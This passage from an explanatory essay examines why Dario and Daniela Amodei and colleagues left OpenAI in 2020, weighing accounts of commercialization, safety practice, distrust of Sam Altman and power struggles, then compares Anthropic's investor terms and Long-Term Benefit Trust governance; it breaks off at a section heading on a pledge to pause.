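Daniela Amodei's job also seems to have changed. She had led safety and policy since May 2020, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic*. OpenAI's December announcement did not mention her or name a successor. Instead, OpenAI promoted Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the API, to senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Altman called making AI safer "a key part of Mira's new role".

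OpenAI said the change would help integrate research, product and safety. This is a reasonable aim, since a safety team that never sees the product can do little to make it safer. But the change also put one executive in charge of safety, products and relations with partners, of which Microsoft was by far the most important. If a safety test threatened to delay a launch, she would have to weigh the two herself, whereas previously a vice president for safety could have argued with her.

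By August 2022 OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers, compared with seven on Christiano's old team. It also had a governance team that studied how to avoid existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Sutskever had recently started spending half his time on safety. This account comes from Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time and had shown a draft of it to Altman and Murati. In March 2026 he added a warning that many of his claims no longer held, that he had given up many of his opinions, and that OpenAI's leaders had a "strong tendency to make misleading statements". His count of Christiano's team is still good evidence because anyone can check it against the names on a published paper, but his impressions of what the leadership cared about deserve less weight.

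Even the growth from seven to 30 is less impressive than it looks, because the seven were all on one team, while the 30 included people on any project that Hilton classed as alignment. Critics thought that some of these projects, most famously InstructGPT, mainly made OpenAI's models more capable.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet. If a user asked it to explain gravity to a child, it might give an explanation or a list of similar questions, since questions often appear in lists. OpenAI's alignment researchers wanted a model that would try to do what the user asked. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method Christiano and others developed from 2017 onward, first for simulated robots and games and then for language.

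The researchers hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages. First, the contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, many of which customers had sent through the API, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. Next, the model produced several answers to the same request and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, they had the language model answer many more requests and adjusted its parameters so that the reward model scored its answers higher.

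OpenAI published the results in January 2022. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For this purpose, training on a few tens of thousands of human judgments and examples had helped more than making the model a hundred times larger. InstructGPT also made things up less often, but it usually followed harmful instructions.

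Christiano and Askell were listed as co-authors for work they had done before leaving. The researchers wanted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, terms they took from a 2021 paper by Askell and her new colleagues at Anthropic.

InstructGPT carried out the plan, described in Christiano's advertisement, for an API "trying to help the user". It came mostly from the 20% of the plan closest to the product. The team also continued with the harder parts, and by August 2022 it had published work on summarizing whole books and on models that criticize their own answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the more ambitious goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to "help us solve all other alignment problems".

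Whether InstructGPT counts as safety research depends on what one is worried about. It made a model do what people intended and gave researchers practice with a method they hoped to extend to more powerful systems. It also made GPT-3 much easier to sell. A researcher who feared mainly that OpenAI was speeding up the race to AGI could fairly have counted it as commercial work instead.

### Lost experts or lost leaders?

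Outsiders worried that OpenAI had lost its safety expertise. One reader of the forum thread wrote that losing Dario Amodei, Olah and Clark made OpenAI look more likely to increase the risks from AI, but that much depended on what Christiano and his team did. When Christiano left too, another reader wondered what alignment research remained, and somebody replied that Leike had just arrived to lead it. The press paid more attention to money. AI Business called OpenAI "something of a Microsoft vassal", and a Financial Times headline, which Matuschak collected in *Anthropic AI*, called Anthropic's founders a "Rebel AI group".

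OpenAI's interpretability research shrank or stalled after the departures because it had depended heavily on Olah, but the rest of its alignment work continued with most of the same people and then grew. Anthropic took more from the group that had scaled up GPT-3, including its lead engineer, its research leader and the two people who had predicted how its performance would improve with size. So OpenAI lost leaders of both scaling and safety, rather than most of its safety expertise, and it later rebuilt much of its safety staff.

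But rebuilding the safety staff did not by itself restore its influence. Dario Amodei had led the safety team and helped decide what OpenAI's largest models would be, so he could press for safety with the authority of someone the company needed to build its next model. Leike was an alignment specialist who had just arrived. Sutskever had that kind of authority, and by 2022 he was spending half his time on safety, but that was more than a year after the split. Hilton, writing while still an employee, thought OpenAI should be putting more of its effort into alignment.

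OpenAI lost safety researchers again in 2024, including its head of alignment, as it had in 2021. Leike resigned in May, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He later joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. If he is right, nearly half of the AGI safety staff left within months, a larger share than the alignment team had lost in the winter of 2020–21. The earlier group had negotiated its exit together, founded one company and said little against OpenAI in public as it left. In 2024 Leike criticized OpenAI openly, and Kokotajlo described his colleagues as "sort of individually giving up". This time most of the people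 leaving were safety specialists, though a few were not, such as Sutskever and John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI.

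## Why did they leave?

Anthropic's founders said almost nothing in public about their quarrels with OpenAI's leaders when they left. Most of what outsiders know comes from two investigations published in spring 2026, more than five years later. One is Hagey and Jin's account in the Wall Street Journal, which To Vima reprinted. The other is Farrow and Marantz's *New Yorker* article, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026); Mowshowitz quotes its passages on Amodei at length. By then each company was worth more than $300 billion and moving toward a stock market listing, so the people who talked to the reporters had a strong interest in which version the public believed.

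### Layoffs and the "countries plan"

The earliest disagreement in Hagey and Jin's account dates from early 2016, before Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. Brockman, visiting the group house that Amodei shared with Daniela and Karnofsky, argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky were wary of broadcasting the boldest predictions, and Amodei thought it better to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman came away believing that the other two wanted to keep the public uninformed. Looking back years later, he decided that the exchange captured a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. But a few months after the argument, Amodei joined OpenAI, where he and Brockman stayed up late together training AI systems to play video games.

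In 2017 an early project called Universe, which aimed to teach AI systems to use computers as people do, was failing. Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and their important contributions. OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 employees. Amodei thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel. One of the dismissed employees later co-founded Anthropic.

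That autumn, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the laboratory could coordinate the other AI companies and eventually help governments agree on how to handle advanced AI. Brockman thought OpenAI could use this idea to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to upset the world order. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

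Jack Clark told the *New Yorker* that Brockman wanted to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma" among nations. Every government might prefer that nobody bought AGI, but each would feel it had to pay, because refusing while its rivals paid would put it in danger. Clark said the scheme "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous."

The two investigations differ on how far this went. Hagey and Jin write that people at OpenAI briefly discussed the idea. Farrow and Marantz, citing several participants and documents from the time, report that executives grew more excited about what became known as the "countries plan" and discussed it with at least one potential donor. They dropped it later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was never serious about it. The documents should count for more than his later denial, but the plan lasted a few weeks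 at most, so it is evidence of how OpenAI's leaders thought rather than of anything they did.

A colleague named Hedley, who opposed the plan, believed Altman dropped it more because he "would lose staff" than because it might cause a war between great powers. If so, the threat of resignations worked in 2017, when OpenAI had no investors or product.

### Two promises

After Musk left the board in early 2018, Altman and Amodei met and agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay as long as Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman promised they would not be. Then, in a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

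All three men confirmed to Farrow and Marantz that they had such an arrangement. Brockman called it informal and said Altman had "unilaterally told us that he'd step down if we ever both asked him to". Brockman said that he and Sutskever had objected, and that the offer was "purely altruistic". Altman denies that he made the promise in exchange for becoming chief executive, and says he took the job only because people asked him to.

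Strictly speaking, Altman could have kept both promises, because people who can remove a chief executive don't necessarily run the company day to day. But Amodei had stayed because he thought the two men had lost their power, and Altman had given them the power to remove Altman himself. The arrangement also bypassed the board, which was responsible for deciding who led OpenAI and learned of the arrangement only later. Of the early quarrels, this one has the strongest evidence, because the men on the other side admit the central fact.

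### Brockman and the language project

Alec Radford's first GPT model opened a new direction for OpenAI's research, and Brockman wanted to work on it. Dario Amodei, the research director, did not want him involved at all. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei on his behalf. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, also refused. When Altman asked her whether there was any way to make it work, she offered to step down as co-leader rather than accept Brockman, and Altman asked her to stay.

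At a staff meeting, Dario then listed his reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. According to Hagey and Jin, Radford was mortified that senior executives were using his preferences to fight each other. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

The Amodeis kept Brockman, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, out of what became the company's most important research. None of the reasons Hagey and Jin report for this has to do with safety. The Amodeis' side won this quarrel, and Dario's team went on to build GPT-2 and GPT-3.

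Amodei did not think he got enough credit for his work at OpenAI. He told people that Altman played down his role, and it annoyed him that Brockman went on a podcast to discuss the Charter, to which Amodei had contributed more than Brockman had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, he learned that Brockman and Altman were about to meet Barack Obama, and he was angry that they had not told him.

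In 2019 Amodei asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November he emailed the board that Amodei would report directly to him and get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman added that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on." The agreement settled a complaint on each side, since Amodei had wanted more recognition and Altman had wanted him to stop running down his colleagues' work.

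### Accusations and peer reviews

The settlement lasted a few months. Then Altman summoned the two Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of plotting against him by getting other employees to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said his source was another senior executive. Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having named her, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

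Farrow and Marantz tell nearly the same story, drawing on Amodei's notes and a person briefed on the meeting. In their version, Altman said he had it on "good authority" that the Amodeis were planning a coup. When he denied saying so, Daniela replied, "You just said that." Altman told the magazine that this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

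Nobody has shown whether the Amodeis encouraged the feedback. Altman had some reason to worry, since Daniela's husband was on the board and would read any complaint sympathetically. But a board whose main power is to dismiss the chief executive needs to hear what the staff think of him, so employees would have done nothing improper by writing to it.

By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one about Daniela, accusing her of creating bureaucratic procedures to get her own way. He first showed it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point. The argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw his review.

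### Amodei's conditions and the 75/25 memo

Late in 2020, while everyone was working from home because of Covid, a group formed around Dario Amodei to start its own company. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

If the head of research had answered only to the board, the chief executive could not have overruled him, and OpenAI would have had something like two leaders. This would also have undone Amodei's November 2019 agreement to report to Altman. Altman could reasonably have refused these demands for ordinary management reasons, whatever he thought about safety.

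In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two kinds. A market company, like OpenAI, believed it would improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

Hagey and Jin do not say whether these are shares of money, staff or attention, but whichever they are, Amodei wanted a company that sold something. Still, this is a striking way to describe OpenAI, which had opened its first product to customers only that June and still employed mainly researchers.

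### What they have said since

OpenAI gave the first public explanation, similar to the memo's, in its notice of 29 December 2020. OpenAI said those leaving expected their new project to involve less product development and more research. It also quoted Altman as looking forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come".

In a sentence that Matuschak quotes, the Financial Times reported in May 2021 that the split "followed differences over the group's direction after it took a landmark $1bn investment" from Microsoft. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the split. The sentence gives only an order of events, but readers have often taken it to mean that Amodei's group left because of Microsoft, and the two people may have meant that.

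At first the founders talked only about what they wanted to build. In March 2022 Daniela said they "really just wanted the opportunity" to bring the group together for a focused bet on reliable AI systems that people could steer and understand. Dario said they had already been making this bet, on "scaling plus safety", inside a larger organization, and had decided that a company wholly devoted to it would be better. He gave much the same account in July 2023, in the interview that became Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said his group had believed more strongly than most of its colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scaling alone would not give them good values. The group's members also trusted each other and wanted to work together, he said.

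In November 2024, Amodei denied that Microsoft or commercialization drove him out, but his denials, which people often cite, are narrower than they sound. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he called it "False" that the group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal, although he said there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the deal. He also denied that they left because they disliked commercialization. They had built GPT-3, he said, and "I was involved in commercialization." His concern was "how do you do it?" He wanted an organization that was cautious and honest, where safety was more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

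He would not discuss anyone else's vision, but he said that a person in his position might think the others were dishonest, and might be right or wrong. He advised leaving with people you trust and building something good enough that competitors copy it. He thought this changed a company far more than arguing with it "if they're your boss".

He has become more critical of OpenAI's leaders since then. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that those leaders had accepted the case for scaling, but that his group did not feel they were taking seriously the need to make such powerful systems controllable and to watch how people and governments used them. That July he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that companies he had worked for used a story about their mission to recruit people, and that he had come to see the story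 "was not sincere". Kantrowitz pointed out that he clearly meant OpenAI. In The Singju Post's transcript (2025), Amodei added that someone who does technical work for a dishonest leader is "just contributing to something bad".

Amodei was bluntest in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His group had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety, he said, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", and he noted that Anthropic's employees disagree with him too. He said the problem was that he could not trust the people he worked for and had seen "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". Business Today (2026) nevertheless summarized the interview as saying he left over concerns about AI safety and governance.

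Daniela has kept to the earlier version. In a 2026 conversation at Stanford, she said they were "running towards something versus running away from something" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

Dario Amodei's public explanation has therefore shifted from what his group wanted to build to what was wrong with the people it left. Commercial rivalry probably accounts for some of the change. Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic's staff call their brand strategy the "healthy alternative", and that Amodei has compared OpenAI to tobacco companies in conversations with colleagues. A company that sells itself as trustworthy benefits if people believe its founders left OpenAI over dishonesty. But rivalry cannot have created the distrust, because Amodei had already written in his private notes while at OpenAI that the problem with the company was Altman.

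### How reliable is the evidence?

Those notes are valuable because Amodei wrote them before he had a competing company to promote. Tom's Guide's *'Almost a sociopathic lack of concern'* describes them as private notes kept over several years. They are still one participant's account of the dispute. Someone who keeps notes on a boss he distrusts may be building a case, and is more likely to write down the meetings that support it. The public has also seen only the lines that journalists chose to print.

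Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, but named none of them. They describe what Amodei felt during the layoffs and what Radford felt at the staff meeting, so they presumably spoke to the two men or to people the two men confided in. A reader cannot tell which, or whether a story about Amodei's vanity came from one of his friends or from someone at OpenAI.

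Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people and Altman, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, and they printed his replies next to the allegations. Mowshowitz, who is harsh about Altman, thought their article was mostly fair but placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism.

The journalist Karen Hao covered the split in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI. Hendrix notes in *Decolonizing the Future* that Hao conducted about 300 interviews with some 260 people, including 90 current or former OpenAI employees. In her chapter *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes people who fear AGI and people who want to rush towards it as preaching "from the same bible", so she has less reason than most to favor Amodei's side or Altman's.

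Agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because only a handful of people witnessed most of the quarrels, and the same few may be the sources for all the accounts. The strongest evidence is what reporters quote from documents, such as the November 2019 email, and what both sides concede, such as the 2018 arrangement about firing Altman.

Almost all of the evidence also concerns Dario and Daniela, so even a complete explanation of why they left would not necessarily explain why the others did. Roughly a dozen other people left that winter, and some of them may rarely have dealt with Altman. An engineer on GPT-3 could have left simply to keep working with Dario. Christiano said he mainly wanted to do more theoretical research.

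The quarrels and the later statements suggest five possible reasons for the departures: commercialization, safety practice, distrust of OpenAI's leaders, a struggle over power and credit, and the wish to run their own laboratory.

### Did commercialization drive them out?

The best evidence that OpenAI's turn to commerce contributed to the departures comes from Amodei's last weeks there. He wrote in his memo that three-quarters of an AI company's effort should go to the public good, and he classed OpenAI as a market company. OpenAI wrote in its notice that his project would do less product work. The two sides described the difference in similar terms at the time, before either had a public account to defend.

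But both described a difference of proportion, and the rest of the evidence counts against any stronger claim. Within about four months of Microsoft's investment becoming public in July 2019, Amodei had asked for a promotion and got it, and he stayed for another year. None of the quarrels that Hagey and Jin describe is about the API, the GPT-3 license or revenue targets. When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei reportedly set conditions about whom he would answer to and work with. If Altman had accepted them, Amodei would presumably have kept working for a company that sold GPT-3.

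He may have set other conditions that nobody has reported, or expected to change the mix himself once he answered only to the board. Still, his conduct is better evidence than his denial in 2024. By then Anthropic was selling its own models and had taken billions from Amazon and Google, so he would have looked hypocritical if he had said he left OpenAI over commerce.

### Safety practice

Hao believes the two sides fundamentally disagreed about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilization. Amodei tried to protect OpenAI's safety commitments, such as the merge-and-assist clause during the Microsoft negotiations. His reaction to the countries plan also suggests that the two sides judged danger differently, since Brockman had presented selling AGI to rival nuclear powers as a way to keep the world stable.

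Nobody has produced an example of a model that Amodei wanted to hold back and OpenAI released anyway. He had supported the staged release of GPT-2, and OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API. He may have lost arguments about these decisions that no source has described, but judging by the public record, OpenAI's releases before he left were not obviously reckless.

Kantrowitz put a related objection to Amodei. Amodei had run the GPT-3 project with half of OpenAI's computing power, which he confirmed was true for a time, and he believed that nobody could work on safety separately from capabilities. The person building the largest model would then seem best placed to make it safe, and by leaving he gave that position to someone else. Amodei answered that training a model does not give you control over when the company releases it, how the company governs itself and manages its staff, or what it tells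 the public.

That answer is fair for most researchers but weaker for him, because by 2020 his sister was the vice president for safety and policy and his brother-in-law sat on the board. Few people at any AI laboratory have had better access to the decisions he listed. If he still could not influence them, lack of access was probably not the main obstacle.

Some may also have resented what OpenAI did with the work of Amodei's team. Amodei says GPT-2 and GPT-3 grew out of alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did not work on a model as small as the first GPT, so his team built bigger ones to study it. OpenAI then turned the result into a product. Hao writes that many people who feared an AI catastrophe came to feel that Altman had taken over their research and twisted it into something they opposed. But she is describing a wider group over several years, and Amodei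 says he helped commercialize the work himself.

### Distrust of Altman

Amodei now gives distrust as his main reason for leaving, and more evidence from the time supports it than supports any other reason. The most serious incident came in June 2019, when Amodei discovered that Microsoft's contract gave it a veto over mergers. He confronted Altman, who denied that the contract contained such a term. Amodei read the clause aloud to him and then made another colleague confirm it. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he doesn't remember this.

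Amodei recalled thinking, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." He exaggerated, since the clause he was defending was one promise among many, but he was right that Microsoft had obtained such a power. Nobody but Altman can now tell whether he was lying or had lost track of one term in a complicated deal.

In both the 2018 promises and the accusation of plotting, Altman reportedly gave one person an assurance or a story that did not fit what he told someone else. Hao describes an apparent compulsion to tell people whatever would win their agreement, which they discovered too late. More charitably, Altman needed two sets of executives who could not stand each other, and a manager who hates conflict might make incompatible promises just to stop people resigning. The explanation would not have mattered much to Amodei, because he could not rely on Altman's word in either case.

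Sutskever later reached a similar conclusion. In autumn 2023 he sent other directors memos questioning whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run OpenAI, supported by some seventy pages of workplace messages. One memo began by listing Altman's consistent patterns of behavior, and according to Tech Brew the first was "Lying." Sutskever is a better witness than a friend of Amodei's would be, because he was one of the two men Amodei wanted out of charge in 2018, and he officiated at Brockman's wedding in 2019. But he wrote the memos three years after the split, and the conduct he was judging included later events.

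Farrow and Marantz found a long series of alleged small deceptions in Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes, but no single piece of conclusive evidence. A colleague might have dismissed most of the alleged deceptions individually. Outsiders have no good way to check Amodei's broader charge, that OpenAI's leaders were insincere about their mission, because it concerns their motives.

### Power and credit

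Hagey and Jin conclude that the reasons for leaving included "personal wounds" and a struggle over power and credit, as well as concerns about safety. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, their account offers plenty of support for the safety explanation but also describes slights, power struggles and Amodei's constant feeling that people overlooked him, especially in his relations with Brockman.

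Some of these stories are convincing because they are so petty. It is hard to see why anyone would invent a quarrel about a slide for Obama. But someone who wanted to make Amodei look vain would gladly have repeated it, and after five years of rivalry, several people at OpenAI had a reason to do so.

Power explains the departures better than wounded pride alone. Relations got worse even after Altman gave Amodei his title and equal publicity in November 2019. Over three years, Amodei asked Altman to keep Brockman and Sutskever from running the company, kept Brockman out of the language project, and finally insisted on answering only to the board. Each step would have made him more independent of the other leaders.

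Amodei would have made much the same demands whether he wanted to run OpenAI or thought its chief executive, Altman, could not be trusted with AGI, so his motive is hard to infer from them. People who know him disagree about which description fits him better. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile by Kantrowitz, mentions his "sharp elbows" and reports that some people see him as a safety-minded leader, while others see someone who wants to control AI and shut out the competition. He may well have wanted more power because he distrusted Altman, in which case both explanations would be true.

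### A laboratory of their own

The founders have given this reason more consistently than any other, from 2022 until Daniela's remarks in 2026. Founders of any company also say this sort of thing. It offends nobody, and it lets Anthropic's founders avoid saying why they could not make their bet on scaling and safety at OpenAI, where for a while they had half the computers.

The November 2019 email partly explains why they left. Amodei's promise to stop denigrating other people's projects implies that he had been doing it. So a year before he left, he already thought OpenAI was putting money and people into the wrong things, which fits his later explanation that he wanted a company where every decision served one bet. Half the computing power was probably as much as any one leader could expect from a laboratory with several lines of research, and a successor to GPT-3 would need much more.

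By the end of 2020, though, OpenAI was coming round to his view of scaling, as he acknowledged in 2025. If the dispute had been only about which research to fund, it should have been getting easier to settle. But he also did not trust OpenAI's leaders to keep their commitment to safety, and the wish for a separate company depended partly on that distrust.

Leaving also depended on money. Hao cites estimates that funding for AI safety research connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. She links the increase partly to GPT-3, which convinced more people that dangerous AI might be close. Amodei had thought about quitting in 2017, when he could have resigned in protest and looked for another job. When he left three years later,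 he could take the people who had built GPT-3 with him, and within five months they had raised $124 million.

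## Did Anthropic's founders object to selling AI?

From 2021, Anthropic's founders could decide for themselves what to build, whose money to take and what to sell. If they had left OpenAI because it sold AI, one would expect them to have avoided selling it. What they did is better evidence of their motives than what they said in interviews, and their decisions in the first two years deserve the most weight. OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and transformed the market, so a choice Anthropic made in 2025 may reveal little about what its founders wanted in 2020. Even the early decisions are not conclusive, because someone can object to selling a product under a boss he distrusts and then willingly sell it himself.

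### Build early, release late

Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that after GPT-2, Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. OpenAI opened its API two weeks after publishing the GPT-3 paper. She writes that before the group left, Amodei and others complained to individual directors that Altman had treated the Microsoft deal and the deployment of GPT-3 as settled, while letting people who disagreed believe they still had a say. This is the closest anyone has come to documenting a quarrel over a product. The quarrel seems to have been about how quickly OpenAI released GPT-3 and who got to decide, since Amodei had never proposed keeping such models off the market permanently.

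Anthropic's founders did roughly what Amodei had recommended. In March 2023 the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in spring 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it was now offering Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic had held the model back for most of a year, and OpenAI had released one to the public first.

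Outsiders can't tell how good the 2022 model was, or whether Anthropic, which still had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, could have run a popular product at the time. But the decision fits the plan Hao describes and is the clearest case of the founders giving up a commercial advantage.

Anthropic never ruled out selling its models, though. When it announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it said it would do the basic research and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people", in a passage Matuschak quotes. Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money", but its first investors presumably expected it to make money eventually.

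### The business

Anthropic began offering Claude in March 2023. A month later, TechCrunch published details of its pitch to investors. The company wanted to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months. Later that year, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. By summer 2025, Anthropic was earning more from its API ($3.1 billion) than OpenAI was from the API business it had started with GPT-3 ($2.9 billion), according to figures the two companies gave investors.

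Amodei told Kahn that companies selling to consumers tend to make money from people's attention, so they have a reason to make their products addictive. Businesses pay for reliability, which he thinks fits better with safety research. He said of the consumer products he dislikes, "it's not that I object in principle", but he doubted that the incentives were right. He had similarly explained earlier that he was concerned with how OpenAI commercialized AI, not whether it did. His view also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since its customers are mostly businesses.

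Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports from the updated filing that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. Just over half of the 2026 revenue, $16.96 billion, came in the third quarter. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic's shares began trading in New York on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion.

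By then Anthropic could not easily have stopped selling. It had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, it had to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to survive a bad year but not to go back to being a research laboratory.

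### Anthropic's investors and OpenAI's

Amodei had objected to a term in OpenAI's 2019 deal that let Microsoft block a merger. Anthropic's own deals with the large cloud companies therefore show which of OpenAI's terms the founders wanted to avoid.

| Term | Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 | Anthropic and its cloud investors, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud supplier | Microsoft only | Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
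| Limit on the investor's return | 20 times the investment | None; the same economic rights as public shareholders |
| Votes | Approval of major decisions, including mergers | Generally none |
| Board | Right to a seat, which Microsoft did not use | Amazon has no seat and no observer |
| Selling the models | Exclusive one-year license to one model | All three resell access to Claude for a fee |
| Later money | Option to invest another $1 billion | Some funding depends on computing capacity or revenue |

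Anthropic gives its strategic partners a special class of shares, Class N. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these have the same rights as its public shares except on voting and conversion, and carry no votes unless the law requires them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the two companies' expected stakes after the listing. Amazon had agreed to limit its ownership to 12%, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, so the two sources may be counting shares differently. On either figure, Amazon owns a large part of Anthropic but has no vote to block a merger.

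The founders also didn't adopt OpenAI's cap on investor returns. They have promised to give away 80% of their personal wealth, and Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, but neither promise limits what Amazon or Google can earn. Judging by these terms, the founders worried much more about investors having power over the company than about them getting rich from it.

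The comparison makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because OpenAI had few alternatives to Microsoft in 2019, whereas Anthropic could choose among investors in 2026. Investors without votes can still exert pressure. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. OpenAI had faced the same kind of pressure from Microsoft in 2022.

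Using three suppliers makes Anthropic less dependent on any one of them. But it must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft whether or not it uses the computers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The three companies also resold 48% of what Anthropic sold in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. All three sell their own AI models too, and Anthropic warned investors that they could favor those.

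### A trust that chooses directors

The founders planned a check on shareholders from the beginning. They wrote a committee for this purpose into their 2021 investment documents, then replaced it in 2023 with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Christiano was one of the first five trustees.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company created the trust. In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. The directors of a public benefit corporation may also consider the public's interests, but the public can't remove them if they don't. So Anthropic gave the trust its own class of stock, with no economic value but the power to elect some of the directors. That number would grow to a majority within four years.

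Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on catastrophic risks and other extreme events, and not to intervene in its "ordinary commercial strategy". They were to ensure that directors would, for example, test a dangerous model carefully before trying to be first to market. Thus, even in their main safeguard against commercial pressure, the founders assumed that the company would sell things.

Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The trust had previously chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, another technology executive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". But the company has set up a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White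 House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan does have years of experience getting potentially dangerous products through regulatory review.

The trust's majority is also less secure than it sounds. It elects four of the seven directors, but one of the four needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. The seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including electing the other three directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The founders lose their special share only if the group holding it includes fewer than three of them for 90 days, and then only after a 450-day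 transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board. At Anthropic he sits on the board, his sister chairs it, and they and their co-founders hold a majority of the votes for three of its seats. This protects the company's mission from shareholders as long as the founders remain committed to it. If the founders' judgment goes wrong, the trustees might find them harder to remove than OpenAI's directors found Altman. The arrangement fits both explanations people give for Amodei's departure, that he distrusted Altman and that he wanted more power himself.

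### The pledge to pause

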